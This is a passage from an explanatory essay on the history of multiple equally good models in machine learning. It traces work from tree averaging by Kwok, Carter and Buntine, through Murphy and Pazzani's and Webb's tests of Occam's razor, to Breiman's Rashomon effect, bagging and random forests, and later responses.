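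They also pruned each tree, replacing some of its lower branches with single leaves. This usually improves accuracy on new cases when the data are noisy. The table gives the error rates of the pruned trees, with the number of wrong answers in brackets. Tree 0 is the one ID3 built without interference.

| Tree | Rain, 2,516 days | Students, 196 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ID3) | 29.61% (745) | 24.49% (48) |
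| 1 | 30.29% (762) | 24.49% (48) |
| 2 | 28.97% (729) | 21.94% (43) |
| 3 | 30.09% (757) | 21.94% (43) |
| 4 | 30.52% (768) | 23.47% (46) |
| 5 | 28.50% (717) | 20.41% (40) |
| 6 | 31.20% (785) | 24.49% (48) |
| 7 | 29.77% (749) | – |

ID3's own tree came third of eight for rain and tied for last for the students. The trees are numbered separately for each task, so the two trees numbered 5 are unrelated.

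### Which differences could be luck

The error rates would have been slightly different on another sample of days or students. For an error rate e measured on n cases, the standard error is

√( e × (1 − e) / n )

At the average error rates, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points for rain and 3.0 for the students. The 95% margins are 1.8 points either way for rain and 5.9 for the students. The student trees' error rates are all within 4.1 points of each other, a difference of eight students, so their ranking means very little.

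These margins apply to one tree at a time. A comparison of two trees on the same test cases depends only on the cases where they disagree. Kwok and Carter call student trees 2, 3 and 5 significantly better than ID3's. Trees 2 and 3 each made five fewer errors than ID3's tree. Even if the trees disagreed on only those five students, two equally good trees would show a gap that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Tree 5 made eight fewer errors, and would meet the threshold only if it and ID3's tree disagreed on no more than 12 students. Kwok and Carter do not give the number of disagreements.

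The rain trees were tested on many more cases. The best tree was right on 68 more days than the worst, a gap of 2.7 points. Luck could produce a gap that large between the best and worst of eight trees, though it would be unlikely to do so between two trees picked in advance. If eight trees were equally good and made independent errors, the best and worst would typically differ by about 2.6 points. These trees probably made many of the same errors, which would reduce the spread due to luck, so some of the difference may be real. There is less reason to think that the best tree is truly better than ID3's, since it was right on only 28 more days. Luck could explain that gap if the two trees disagreed on more than about 200 days.

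### What a vote reveals

Trees with similar error rates can still make different errors. Kwok and Carter didn't count how often their trees disagreed, but their results from combining trees give indirect evidence. If three trees always gave the same answer, a majority vote would give that answer too, so voting couldn't improve accuracy.

Kwok and Carter combined trees by averaging the trees' probabilities of rain and predicting the more likely outcome. An unpruned tree always gives a probability of 0 or 1, so combining three of them this way is the same as taking a majority vote.

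| Average error for rain | Unpruned | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Single trees | 31.94% | 29.87% |
| Three trees with a common root | 31.45% | 29.31% |
| Three trees with a common second-level question | 30.74% | 28.93% |
| Three dissimilar trees | 28.81% | 27.88% |

Individually, the pruned trees in the dissimilar groups were about as accurate as those in the common-root groups, with average errors of 29.8% and 29.9%. Combining the trees reduced the error by about 1.9 points in the dissimilar groups and about 0.6 in the common-root groups. All six dissimilar groups also beat the best single tree, but these results are not independent because the groups shared trees and test days.

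Even these trees were not very different from each other. Judging by the groups that Kwok and Carter list, the eight rain trees had only two different root questions, so at least two of any three trees start with the same question. Kwok and Carter said that there were only two or three good questions near the top for the weather data.

The votes also put a lower limit on how often the trees disagreed. Suppose exactly one of three trees is wrong on a share c of the days, and exactly two are wrong on a share b. A majority vote corrects the error in the first case, but overrules the one correct tree in the second. Therefore

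average error of the three trees − error of their vote = (c − b) / 3

Before pruning, rain trees 0, 1 and 2 had an average error of 31.5%, and their majority vote had an error of 28.4%. For the vote to be 3.1 points better, the share of days when exactly one tree was wrong must be 9.3 points larger than the share when exactly two were wrong. The trees therefore disagreed on at least 9.3% of the test days, or about 234 days. They had agreed on all 3,000 training days, because ID3 keeps adding questions until it classifies every training case correctly.

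The true share of conflicts may be much higher, because b is unknown. Trees can also disagree when voting brings no improvement. Before pruning, the vote of trees 0, 4 and 5, which share a root, was slightly worse than their average (31.5% against 31.3%). They may have disagreed often, with the majority wrong in about half of those cases.

Kwok and Carter also tried larger groups. For pruned trees, the average error on rain fell to 27.5% with three trees and 27.0% with six, then rose to 27.2% with all eight. The error on the student data fell from 23.0% for single trees to 18.8% for six, and was 19.9% for all seven. They concluded that extra trees eventually make performance slightly worse, but the increases amount to only about six more misclassified days and two more misclassified students, too few to support that conclusion. They had also run out of different trees to add, and said a better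 way of producing them was a key task for future work.

### Choosing one tree or weighing many

Kwok and Carter took the idea of combining a few good trees from Wray Buntine, who was also working in Sydney. Buntine analysed tree building with Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to each possible model. This starts from a prior, the model's probability before anyone looks at the data, and rises or falls according to how well the model fits. The result is the posterior probability. A forecast should then use every tree T, weighted by its posterior:

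P(rain tomorrow) = Σ P(T | training cases) × P(rain tomorrow | T)

Suppose there are only three trees, with posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first gives a 0% chance of rain tomorrow, and the other two give 100%. Someone who uses only the most probable tree will predict a dry day, but averaging the three forecasts, weighted by the trees' probabilities, gives a 60% chance of rain. Kwok and Carter borrow an example about a military commander who is unsure where the enemy is. Choosing one model is like picking the most likely location and acting as if the enemy were certainly there.

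If one tree has nearly all the probability, the two methods give almost the same forecast. They can differ a lot when many trees are about equally probable, which often happens when there are few training cases. Buntine (1991) observed in *Learning Classification Trees* that a small data set may well leave very many different-looking trees with similarly high posterior probabilities. This comes close to the Rashomon effect, though trees that look different may still give the same answers, as the tree starting with humidity did.

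The full average could not be computed because there are too many trees. With N yes/no questions there are 2^N kinds of case, and 2^(2^N) ways to assign a yes/no answer to each kind. Five questions allow more than four billion ways. The weather data has 35 attributes, so no computer could go through all the trees. In 1994 researchers listed every consistent tree, but only for very small problems.

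The prior was a harder problem, because a faster computer would not remove the need for one. Buntine considered what would happen if the answer for one kind of case gave no information about the answer for any other. With 15 yes/no questions there are about 32,000 kinds of case, so a learner would need tens of thousands of examples, or hundreds of thousands if the data were noisy. Tree programs did well with a few hundred or a few thousand. Buntine concluded that they must rely on the assumption that similar cases tend to have similar answers and that simpler trees are more likely to be right. This inductive bias is a prior, but it doesn't specify exactly how much more probable a simple tree should be than a complicated one. Kwok and Carter avoided the question by giving all their trees equal weight.

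By 1991 Buntine, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, had a more systematic approximation called an option tree. At each node, an option tree keeps the best question and any others that score nearly as well, along with the branches that follow from each. One structure can therefore store many trees that begin the same way, and a program can average their predictions using approximate posterior weights. Buntine also tried averaging five randomly grown trees with equal weights, which resembles the later methods of bagging and random forests.

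The tests used 12 data sets, each randomly divided into training and test cases 20 times. Averaging over option trees with a prior that made every tree structure equally likely was the only method that consistently gave the best predictions. It often improved accuracy by as much as two percentage points when the program looked two questions ahead. Choosing the single most probable tree was less reliable because the result depended heavily on the prior. With large training sets, ordinary pruned trees did about as well as averaging.

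Averaging sometimes needed about ten times as much computing time and memory, and the result was harder to read. Buntine accepted that some users would want a single tree as an explanation. Jacobsen could adopt the soybean program's rules because a plant pathologist could read them and check them against experience. The pruned rain trees had about 500 nodes (questions and leaves) each. To find out why three of them had predicted rain, a forecaster would have to follow a path through each tree, and might find three different reasons.

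## Every tree that fits twenty cases (1994)

Kwok and Carter compared only a handful of trees. In 1986 Quinlan had mentioned generating every tree consistent with the training cases and keeping the simplest, but he thought this feasible only for small problems. Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, chose problems that were small enough and ran the search on a massively parallel computer. They kept every consistent tree and measured how well each did on cases outside the training set.

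### Five features and 32 cases

Murphy and Pazzani's main problem had five yes/no features, X, Y, Z, A and B. The right answer, which they write as "XYZ or AB", was yes if X, Y and Z were all true, or if A and B were both true. Five features allow 32 possible cases, and the answer is yes for 11 of them. In each of 100 trials, they picked 20 cases at random for training and kept the other 12 for testing. Only one of the 2¹², or 4,096, ways to label the 12 test cases is right, and the training cases don't rule out any of the others.

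The computer built every consistent tree that met two conditions, which Murphy and Pazzani chose to match what programs like ID3 can produce. Each question had to divide the training cases that reached it, and a branch had to end once all its training cases had the same answer. Murphy and Pazzani measured a tree's size by its number of questions. Every end point held at least one of the 20 training cases, so no tree could have more than 20 end points, or 19 questions.

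A correct tree for "XYZ or AB" needs at least 8 questions. If the first two are about A and then B, a "no" to either still leaves X, Y and Z to check. Those three questions therefore appear in two places, for a total of 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. There are 72 such trees, because either A or B can come first and each of the two groups of three questions can be in any of six orders.

The table gives the average number of consistent trees for some of the sizes.

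| Questions in the tree | Consistent trees | Right on all 12 unseen cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 | 117.1 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 377.0 | 17.8 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1,799.9 | 50.2 | 2.8% |
| 13 | 5,068.9 | 66.6 | 1.3% |
| 16 | 1,910.6 | 14.8 | 0.8% |
| 19 | 113.8 | 0 | 0% |

Someone who knew the correct size in advance and picked an 8-question tree at random would get a correct one about once in 21 attempts. At 13 questions, the most common size, the chance was about one in 76. All 72 of the smallest correct trees fit any training set, but on average only 17.8 of them met the two conditions, because the rest contained a question that the 20 training cases gave no reason to include.

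The averages for all sizes add up to about 27,000 trees, although not every trial had trees of every size. That is more than six times the number of ways to label the unseen cases, so many of the trees must have given the same labels and differed only in structure.

### Choosing the smallest tree

Murphy and Pazzani ran 1,000 trials to test the rule "prefer the simplest". In 999 of them, the smallest tree that fit all 20 training cases had fewer than 8 questions. A tree that small can't express "XYZ or AB", so it must be wrong on at least one of the other 12 of the 32 cases.

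When the smallest tree was compared with a larger one picked at random, it was still more often the more accurate of the two, for nearly every difference in size. The same was true of the smaller of any two consistent trees, and its advantage generally grew with the difference in size.

Both results can hold because nearly all the larger trees were wrong somewhere too, and accuracy depends on how many cases a tree gets wrong. For example, X, Y and Z are all true in three cases where A and B are not both true. If all three cases fall outside the training set, a two-question tree that uses only A and B fits all 20 training cases but gets three of the 12 unseen cases wrong, for an accuracy of 75%. This should happen in about 4% of random samples, and the smallest tree had two questions in 49 of the 1,000 trials. A tree with 13 questions can fit the same 20 cases and make more than three mistakes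 on the unseen ones.

In the first 100 trials, trees with 5 questions had a lower average error than trees with 4, and trees with 7 had a lower one than trees with 6. The average error then rose steadily from 7 questions to 16. The averages for different sizes come from different sets of trials, so they don't by themselves show that larger trees are more accurate. A 4-question tree exists only when the sample allows one, and Murphy and Pazzani found that such samples tended to give higher error rates overall.

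A fairer comparison uses only trials whose smallest trees were the same size. Even then, when the smallest trees had 4 or 6 questions, they did not have the lowest average error. The next table shows which tree size was most likely to be the most accurate for each size of smallest tree.

| Questions in the smallest consistent tree | Trials out of 1,000 | Best size to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 2 |
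| 3 | 17 | 5 |
| 4 | 300 | 5 |
| 5 | 351 | 5 |
| 6 | 211 | 8 |
| 7 | 71 | 8 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 |

In 599 of the trials, the best tree size was larger than the smallest available. The difference was clearest when the smallest tree had 6 questions. A randomly chosen 8-question tree was more accurate than the 6-question tree 56.0% of the time, equally accurate 20.8% of the time, and less accurate otherwise. When the smallest tree had 7 questions, the 8-question tree had only a slight advantage, being more accurate 34.5% of the time and less accurate 31.2% of the time.

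Knowing the correct tree size did not always help. When the smallest tree had 5 questions, it was more likely to beat than to lose to a tree of any larger size, even though expressing the concept required 8 questions.

The results in the table depend on the concept being learned, so Murphy and Pazzani do not recommend using the table as a general policy. They point out that if "XYZ or AB" were the only concept a learner ever had to learn, the best policy would be to ignore the training data and always return that answer.

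### Other samples and other problems

The small trees might have done badly because of unlucky samples. For instance, a training set with hardly any "yes" cases can be fitted by a very small tree that will fail on a test set full of them. Murphy and Pazzani therefore removed every trial with fewer than 5 or more than 8 "yes" cases in training, or with any feature true in fewer than 7 or more than 13 cases. In the remaining 69 trials, 4-question trees still had a higher average error than 5-question trees. Murphy and Pazzani also built training sets with two cases, where possible, for every end point of a correct tree. With these sets, 7-question trees still did substantially better than 6-question trees.

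Another possible explanation was that 20 cases were too few for such a complicated concept, so they trained on 31 of the 32. Smaller trees again did worse, but this result was almost guaranteed. A tree with fewer than 8 questions must misclassify at least one of the 32 cases, so if it fits the 31 training cases, it must get the remaining one wrong.

Simpler concepts gave Occam's razor more support. When the answer depended on A alone, or on A and B together, the smallest trees were the most accurate, although error did not rise with every increase in size.

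Two data sets from a public collection gave mixed results. On the lenses data, which has 24 cases and three classes, the smallest trees were not always the most accurate. Error rose steadily with tree size on the shuttle-landing data, which has 277 cases, as a supporter of Occam's razor would expect.

Murphy and Pazzani acknowledge that their results may depend on training sets that were small compared with the correct tree. They could not use many features, or any measured on a continuous scale, because the number of possible trees grows too quickly. They expected much harder problems to be beyond even future parallel supercomputers, though researchers have since listed near-best trees for much larger data sets by limiting the trees' size. The largest trees may have made relatively few errors because the two conditions on trees excluded those with useless questions.

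### What the theorem guarantees

Quinlan presented the preference for simpler trees as common sense, but he also cited mathematical support. He and Judea Pearl had each derived upper bounds on a model's expected error that, for a training set of a given size, rise with the model's complexity. The best-known result of this kind is in *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987), which proves that a fast method for finding a nearly smallest hypothesis consistent with the observations is also a fast way to learn a hypothesis that, with high probability, predicts with a low error rate.

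The proof that Kearns and Vazirani give in their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* is short. Suppose that the learner chooses from a list of N rules, and that the m training cases are independent draws from the same source as later cases. A rule with an error rate above e gets one random case right with a probability below 1 − e, and gets all m right with a probability below (1 − e)ᵐ. There are at most N such rules on the list, so

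chance that any rule with an error rate above e fits all m cases ≤ N × (1 − e)ᵐ

With five yes/no features, there are 12 rules that use at most one feature. If one of them fits 20 random cases, its error rate is at most 24%, with 95% confidence. If we allow all 2³² possible rules on the 32 combinations of feature values, the same calculation gives a limit of 72%, which is worse than the 50% error rate of tossing a coin.

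Simplicity matters in the proof only because it keeps N small. Few rules have short descriptions, so a list of simple rules is a short list. A short list of complicated rules would give the same guarantee if someone wrote it before seeing the data. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) point out in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that Pearl recognised this in 1978, when he wrote that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

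They nevertheless see a practical reason to start with simple rules. The guarantee is useful only if the list contains a rule that fits, and nobody knows in advance how complex the right rule is. Because complexity has a minimum, a learner can start there and raise the limit until the list includes the right rule. It may not be able to start with the most complex rule and work down, because there may be no upper limit on complexity.

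The theorem also doesn't compare two rules that both fit. As Murphy and Pazzani note, it limits the error of a rule from the short list but doesn't imply that rules outside the list do worse on average. It also doesn't apply to their main test, because they counted errors only on cases missing from the training set. The theorem is about errors on all cases from the source, including repeats of training cases.

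### Webb's larger trees

Geoffrey Webb, at Deakin University in Australia, looked for evidence against Occam's razor in real data. In *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996), he tested what he called the "Occam thesis", which holds that if two plausible classifiers give the same answers on the training set, the simpler one will more often than not be more accurate on other cases.

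Webb's program C4.5X enlarges the trees built by C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3. It looks for regions that contain no training cases, where the tree's label is a by-product of how it classified cases elsewhere. In Webb's illustration, the C4.5 tree splits only on whether A is at most 5. All three training cases that meet this condition are positive, so the tree labels any new case that meets it positive, even if B is above 5. But no training case has both A at most 5 and B above 5, and all five with B above 5 are negative. A new case in that region therefore resembles the three positive cases in A and the five negative cases in B.

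To compare such evidence, C4.5X scores a group of T cases, P of which belong to the proposed class, as

(P + 1) / (T + 2)

Three cases that are all positive score 4/5 (0.80), while five that are all negative score 6/7 (0.86). The program adds a question that separates off the empty region and changes that region's label to negative, which leaves the answers on the training cases the same.

Webb ran the program on 13 data sets, randomly splitting each one 100 times into 80% training and 20% test cases. These are some of the results for unpruned trees, where size counts both questions and end points.

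| Data set | Average size, C4.5 | Average size, C4.5X | Accuracy, C4.5 | Accuracy, C4.5X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart disease | 66.7 | 100.2 | 72.8% | 74.4% |
| Glass type | 43.0 | 69.7 | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| Pima Indians diabetes | 164.8 | 238.8 | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Breast cancer, Wisconsin | 38.1 | 64.0 | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| Hypothyroid | 29.4 | 47.5 | 99.51% | 99.46% |

The larger trees had higher average accuracy on 12 of the 13 data sets, both with and without pruning. Of the 26 comparisons, Webb counted 15 significant gains and two significant losses, both on the hypothyroid data. The gains were small, at most 1.6 percentage points. The significance tests probably overstate the certainty, because the 100 divisions of each data set reuse the same cases, and three of the data sets describe the same 3,772 cases with different answers to predict.

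Even so, Webb's results are good evidence that a program can improve a consistent tree by making it larger. They don't show that larger trees are usually better, because C4.5X adds a question only when nearby cases support the change. Webb acknowledges this and doesn't recommend complexity for its own sake. He also found that adding questions to pruned trees gave higher accuracy than adding them to unpruned trees on eight of the 13 data sets.

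Webb's program replaces a preference for small trees with the other assumption Buntine had identified, that similar cases tend to have similar answers. Webb still saw practical reasons to choose a simple model, which is easier to understand, explain and use. But Breiman later described a conflict between simplicity and accuracy, which he called the Occam dilemma.

### Replies in defence of the razor

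Some of the replies questioned whether counting nodes is a good way to measure simplicity. Webb himself pointed out that the rules "age 20 to 40" and "age 20 to 30, or age 30 to 40" have different lengths but give the same answer for everyone, so length alone can't determine accuracy.

In *Message Length as an Effective Ockham's Razor in Decision Tree Induction*, Needham and Dowe (2001) proposed measuring a hypothesis by the length of the message needed to describe it, and found that this measure supported Occam's razor. In *Occam's Razor and a Non-Syntactic Measure of Decision Tree Complexity*, Paul (2004) used a measure based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. By this measure, Webb's enlarged trees were simpler on average than the originals.

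These replies show that Webb's results count against one version of the razor, and not necessarily against others. But a learning algorithm needs a measure of simplicity before anyone knows which tree will do better. If defenders can change the measure after each unfavourable result, no experiment can refute the razor.

Esmeir and Markovitch (2007), in *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, kept tree size as the measure and argued that earlier experiments had covered too few problems. They couldn't list every consistent tree for realistic data, so they sampled them. Across many real-world data sets, a smaller tree was likely to be more accurate, and the relationship was statistically significant for most of them.

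This agrees with Murphy and Pazzani's comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and it is stronger evidence about ordinary practice than results from one artificial concept. It is also compatible with Webb's results, because a particular larger tree, chosen for a good reason, can outperform smaller trees even if smaller trees are better on average.

### Complex concepts and prior knowledge

How well Occam's razor works depends on which concepts a learner is likely to encounter. If all 4,096 ways of labelling the 12 unseen cases were equally likely, every tree would get six right on average, whatever its size. Webb accepts a general version of this argument, which Cullen Schaffer proved in 1994, but doubts that it applies to real tasks. People choose features they expect to be related to the answer, so real tasks are not a random sample of all possible tasks.

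Webb also describes Murphy's 1995 follow-up study. Preferring simple trees worked well when a simple tree described the concept best, and the same held for complex trees. The smallest trees also beat the average consistent tree when Murphy added irrelevant features to the data.

Murphy and Pazzani concluded that a learner who knows nothing about the concept, or which concepts are likely, should prefer simpler hypotheses. This works for simple concepts, but a general preference for complexity is unlikely to work for complex ones because too many complex hypotheses fit the data. They thought a learner could reliably learn a complex concept only with some reason to favour particular complex hypotheses, such as knowledge of the field or combinations of concepts the learner already has.

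Their example can illustrate this. A learner that already had "XYZ" and "AB" as separate concepts could test for each with a single question. The correct tree would then need two questions instead of eight, so a learner that prefers small trees would be much more likely to find it.

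## Breiman names the Rashomon effect (2001)

Murphy and Pazzani wanted to know which of many consistent trees would predict best. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, was more concerned with what people conclude from the model they choose. A medical researcher who fits an equation to patients' records often uses it to say which factors affect survival. That conclusion has little support if many other equations fit about as well and contain different factors.

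Breiman divided data analysts into two cultures. Data modellers, who by his estimate made up 98% of statisticians, assume that the data came from a particular kind of random process, such as a linear equation plus noise, and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts well on held-out cases. Breiman had joined the second group during thirteen years as a consultant, working on problems such as forecasting ozone in Los Angeles. When he returned to academia at Berkeley in 1980, he found that articles in the leading theoretical journal all began by assuming a model.

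Breiman objected that the conclusions then describe the model's mechanism, and may be wrong about nature's if the model is a poor copy of it. Statisticians checked for this by running goodness-of-fit tests and examining the residuals, the differences between a model's predictions and the real values. Breiman thought these checks were too weak. He had simulated data with seven variables and a controlled amount of curvature, and the standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme.

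Breiman asked readers to imagine two statisticians who fit different kinds of model to the same data. Both models pass the usual checks, but they give different accounts of how the data arose and lead to different conclusions. Checks that only pass or fail a model can't show which of the two is better. He quoted a warning from McCullagh and Nelder's 1989 textbook that data often support several models almost equally. He complained that medical journals took no interest in whether another survival model would fit equally well and support a different conclusion.

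Breiman preferred to judge models by their accuracy on held-out cases. This gives each model a score, which can separate models that a pass-or-fail test can't. But the models in his own examples had about the same scores.

### The film and the three examples

In Breiman's summary of the Japanese film *Rashomon*, four people from different vantage points see an incident in which one person dies and another is supposedly raped. In court they report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. Breiman compared the data to the facts and the models to the stories. He applied the term "Rashomon effect" to models within one class, such as linear equations or decision trees.

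His first example was choosing the best five variables out of 30 for a linear equation. The number of possible choices is

30! / (5! × 25!) = 142,506

Analysts usually keep the equation with the smallest sum of squared errors. Breiman said that many other equations generally come within 1% of that sum, on the training cases or on a test set, and he printed three to show what such equations could look like.

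| Equation | Variables it uses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 8, 12, 17, 27 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 15, 21, 22 |
| 3 | 2, 7, 8, 11, 28 |

Variable 8 is the only one that appears twice, with a weight of −0.6 in the first equation and −13.2 in the third. Breiman calls the equations "possible pictures" and names no data set, so he may have made them up as an illustration.

The other two examples came from his own experiments. When he removed a random 2 to 3% of the training data and grew a new decision tree, the tree could be quite different from the original but have almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data with three input variables, starting from different small random weights each time. The runs ended in 32 distinct minima, or settings of the weights at which training could settle. These had about equal test errors, but he said that each gave a different picture.

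Breiman spends only a few sentences on each experiment. He doesn't identify the data, give the error rates, say how large the network was or explain how he decided that two trees or two minima were different. The missing explanation matters for the network because swapping two of its internal units changes the weights without changing any answer. He also doesn't report how often the models gave different answers for the same case. The examples are therefore evidence that the models differed in form, but some may have made nearly identical predictions.

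### Instability

Breiman connected the effect to instability, which he had studied earlier. In *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, Breiman (1996) calls a method unstable if a small change in the data can cause a large change in the models it produces. This happens when many different models have about the same error, because a slight change in the data is then enough to change which one has the lowest error. The Rashomon effect among the available models thus makes the method that chooses one of them unstable.

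Decision trees, neural networks and linear equations built from a few selected variables are all unstable. Breiman's main example of a stable method was ridge regression, which keeps every variable but limits the size of the weights. He also gave the example of the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts a new case from the most similar training cases.

One of his simulations shows that models can fit the data about equally well even when some are much closer to the truth. He generated 60 cases with 30 variables from an equation he knew. He then left out each case in turn and had the computer select a six-variable equation using the other 59, which produced 60 equations. Their distances from the true equation varied about ten times as much as their fit to the data. With the garotte, a more stable method that shrinks the weights, the two varied about equally. Some models in a Rashomon set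 may therefore be much better than others, even though the available data can't show it.

Breiman's remedy was to add random noise to the recorded answers, select a new equation, repeat this 50 times and average the results. He measured the benefit by comparing the error of the model he chose with that of the model he would have chosen with unlimited test data. On his scale, averaging reduced the difference from 10.5 to 4.9. But the average of many six-variable equations usually contains far more than six variables, so it is no longer simple.

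### Bagging and random forests

Breiman applied the same idea to trees in *Bagging Predictors* (1996). Bagging draws N cases at random from a training set of N, putting each one back before the next draw. Some cases appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. The program grows a tree from this sample, repeats the process (50 times in his tests), and combines the trees' predictions by vote.

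A calculation based on one of Breiman's examples shows why voting can help. Suppose 90% of patients with certain symptoms need treatment, and 60% of the trees recommend it.

single tree: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% correct

majority vote: 90% correct

The majority always recommends treatment, which is the best possible answer for these patients. If only 40% of the trees recommended treatment, a single tree would be right 42% of the time and the majority vote would be right only 10% of the time. Voting strengthens whatever tendency the trees share, and Breiman warned that it can make poor classifiers worse. On six data sets, bagging did not change the error rate of the nearest-neighbour method, which is stable.

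Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, made the trees differ more. At each step, the program may choose only from a few randomly selected variables, so even trees grown from similar samples ask different questions. He proved an upper limit on the error of a large forest:

error ≤ ρ × (1 − s²) / s²

Here s is the strength of the trees, the average margin by which votes for the right answer exceed votes for the leading wrong one. The correlation ρ measures how much the trees tend to be right and wrong on the same cases. If there are two classes and the trees are right 80% of the time on average, s is 0.6. A correlation of 0.5 then limits the error to 89%, which is useless, while a correlation of 0.1 limits it to 18%. Breiman expected the real error to be well below the limit, but used the formula as a guide to what makes a good forest. A forest works best when its trees are accurate but make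 different mistakes, so it makes use of the Rashomon effect.

The table combines results from the bagging paper and the 2001 essay. For each data set, Breiman held out a random 10% of the cases, measured the error on them, and averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Data set | One tree | 50 bagged trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean disease | 8.6% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Glass type | 30.4% | 23.6% | 22.0% |
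| Radar signals | 11.2% | 7.9% | 5.5% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 23.9% | 24.2% |

The soybean data has 683 cases, so the forest's advantage over one tree is equivalent to about 20 more correct diagnoses.

A forest's vote picks a disease, but it doesn't show which tree's reasons, if any, reflect the real cause. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He recalled showing some Colorado judges a tree that explained delays in criminal cases. One of its questions separated out District N, where cases took longer. He overheard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." But by Breiman's own account of trees, removing a few per cent of the cases might have produced a tree that did not mention District N.

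### What Breiman drew on

Breiman knew about the earlier work on averaging trees. In the bagging paper, which Quinlan edited for the journal, he cites Buntine, a 1990 printing of Kwok and Carter's paper, and a 1993 paper by Heath, Kasif and Salzberg. He says their work has "some of the flavor of bagging". He gives more credit to Yali Amit and Donald Geman, whose 1997 work on recognising handwriting was the starting point for random forests.

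Breiman's 2001 essay cites none of the three papers on averaging trees. It doesn't cite Murphy and Pazzani or Webb either, though he recommends a 1999 article on Occam's razor that discusses the debate they took part in. The essay also doesn't cite Shaw and Gaines or Trice and Davis. Its closest reference to expert systems is a 1987 paper by Cestnik, Kononenko and Bratko, which Breiman mentions only for an error rate.

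Breiman cites other statisticians on the multiplicity of models, and he wrote in 1996 that he first encountered the effects of instability while comparing methods of linear regression. There is no sign that he took the idea from research on expert knowledge, though a reference list can't show everything an author has read. He cites the tree-averaging papers as work related to the remedy.

### Two variables that can replace each other

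Breiman thought one could use a forest without giving up on explanation. To find out how much a forest relies on a variable, he shuffled that variable's values among the cases and measured how much the error rose. He tried this on records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables per patient.

Peter Gregory of Stanford had earlier concluded that variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 were the important ones. Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron then repeated a similar selection on 500 random resamples of the data and selected none of the four in more than 60% of them. In Breiman's own logistic regression, a standard method for yes/no outcomes, variables 7 and 11 came out as important. With only those two variables, its error rate was 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% from predicting that everyone survives.

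The forest had an error rate of 12.3% and identified variables 12 and 17 as important. Using either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%, and using both was no better. The two variables were highly correlated, so either could replace the other, like fever and cough in the first clinic. Breiman thought this explained the low percentages in the resamples, because once a method has selected one of the pair, adding the other does little to improve its predictions.

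The forest therefore showed better than the regression where the predictive value lay, but it could not show which of variables 12 and 17 mattered to the patients' survival. In a comment published with the essay, Efron asked in what sense any of these variables was "important". He pointed out that variable 19 had appeared in 59% of the resamples, almost as often as 12 or 17 (60%). Breiman replied that importance still had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

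In another comment, Bruce Hoadley, of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, went further and proposed a half-serious "Ping-Pong theorem", which said that his company and Breiman could keep beating each other's best model forever. If so, for any accurate model that depends on a certain variable, someone could build an equally accurate one without it. This is plausible for credit records, where hundreds of measures overlap, but it can't be true of a variable that carries information found nowhere else.

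### Choosing a model for later use

Hoadley had seen the Rashomon effect in his own work. He built credit scorecards, which add up points for a customer's characteristics, and found that every version with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on the test sample. He kept the one with 27. Fair, Isaac also had samples from one, two and three years later, and his scorecard did better on all of them than a more traditional one with fewer characteristics.

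Such later samples are rare. Hoadley warned that a test sample is usually a random part of the current population, while a lender needs a model for future customers. His company therefore rebuilt some of its main models every 18 to 24 months. It also limited the influence of individual characteristics, in case their relation to repayment changed. These are ways of choosing among models that perform about equally well on the test sample. Breiman accepted the warning and recommended building the model with data gathered in the new setting.

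The statistician David Cox disagreed with most of the essay and raised a similar problem. People often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data, such as the effect on cancer rates of reducing the medical use of X-rays by 10%. Cox thought such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed, and accepted that a model based on scientific knowledge was reasonable when there was too little data to base predictions on. This concession limits his case for held-out accuracy.

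Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, makes the point more strongly. Testing on held-out cases assumes that they are statistically equivalent to the new cases of interest, and he finds this assumption very strange in most of science. He also rejects Breiman's view of what statisticians claim when they use a model. For Kass, a model is an approximation that describes regularity and variation for some purpose, and the analyst should try to find where it fails.

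His example is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 study of the *Federalist* papers, twelve of which either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison might have written. Their analysis of word counts favoured Madison for all twelve, decisively for ten. They then checked whether a few words had too much influence, and whether simpler methods gave the same result. Such checks are a good answer to Breiman's story of the two statisticians when different models lead to the same conclusion, but the models of the hepatitis data did not.

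### Rudin's reply to the Occam dilemma

Breiman thought the Occam dilemma arose because the most accurate models were generally complex. He advised analysts to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model. Rudin argues that the Rashomon effect, which Breiman himself named, removes the dilemma.

She argues that if very many models predict about equally well, some of them are probably simple. She treats models as points in a space where similar models lie close together. A large Rashomon set is likely to contain whole regions of complicated models. If simple models can approximate complicated ones closely enough, each of these regions also contains a simple model, which is therefore in the Rashomon set. For example, the region around a complicated curve includes smoother curves that make almost the same predictions.

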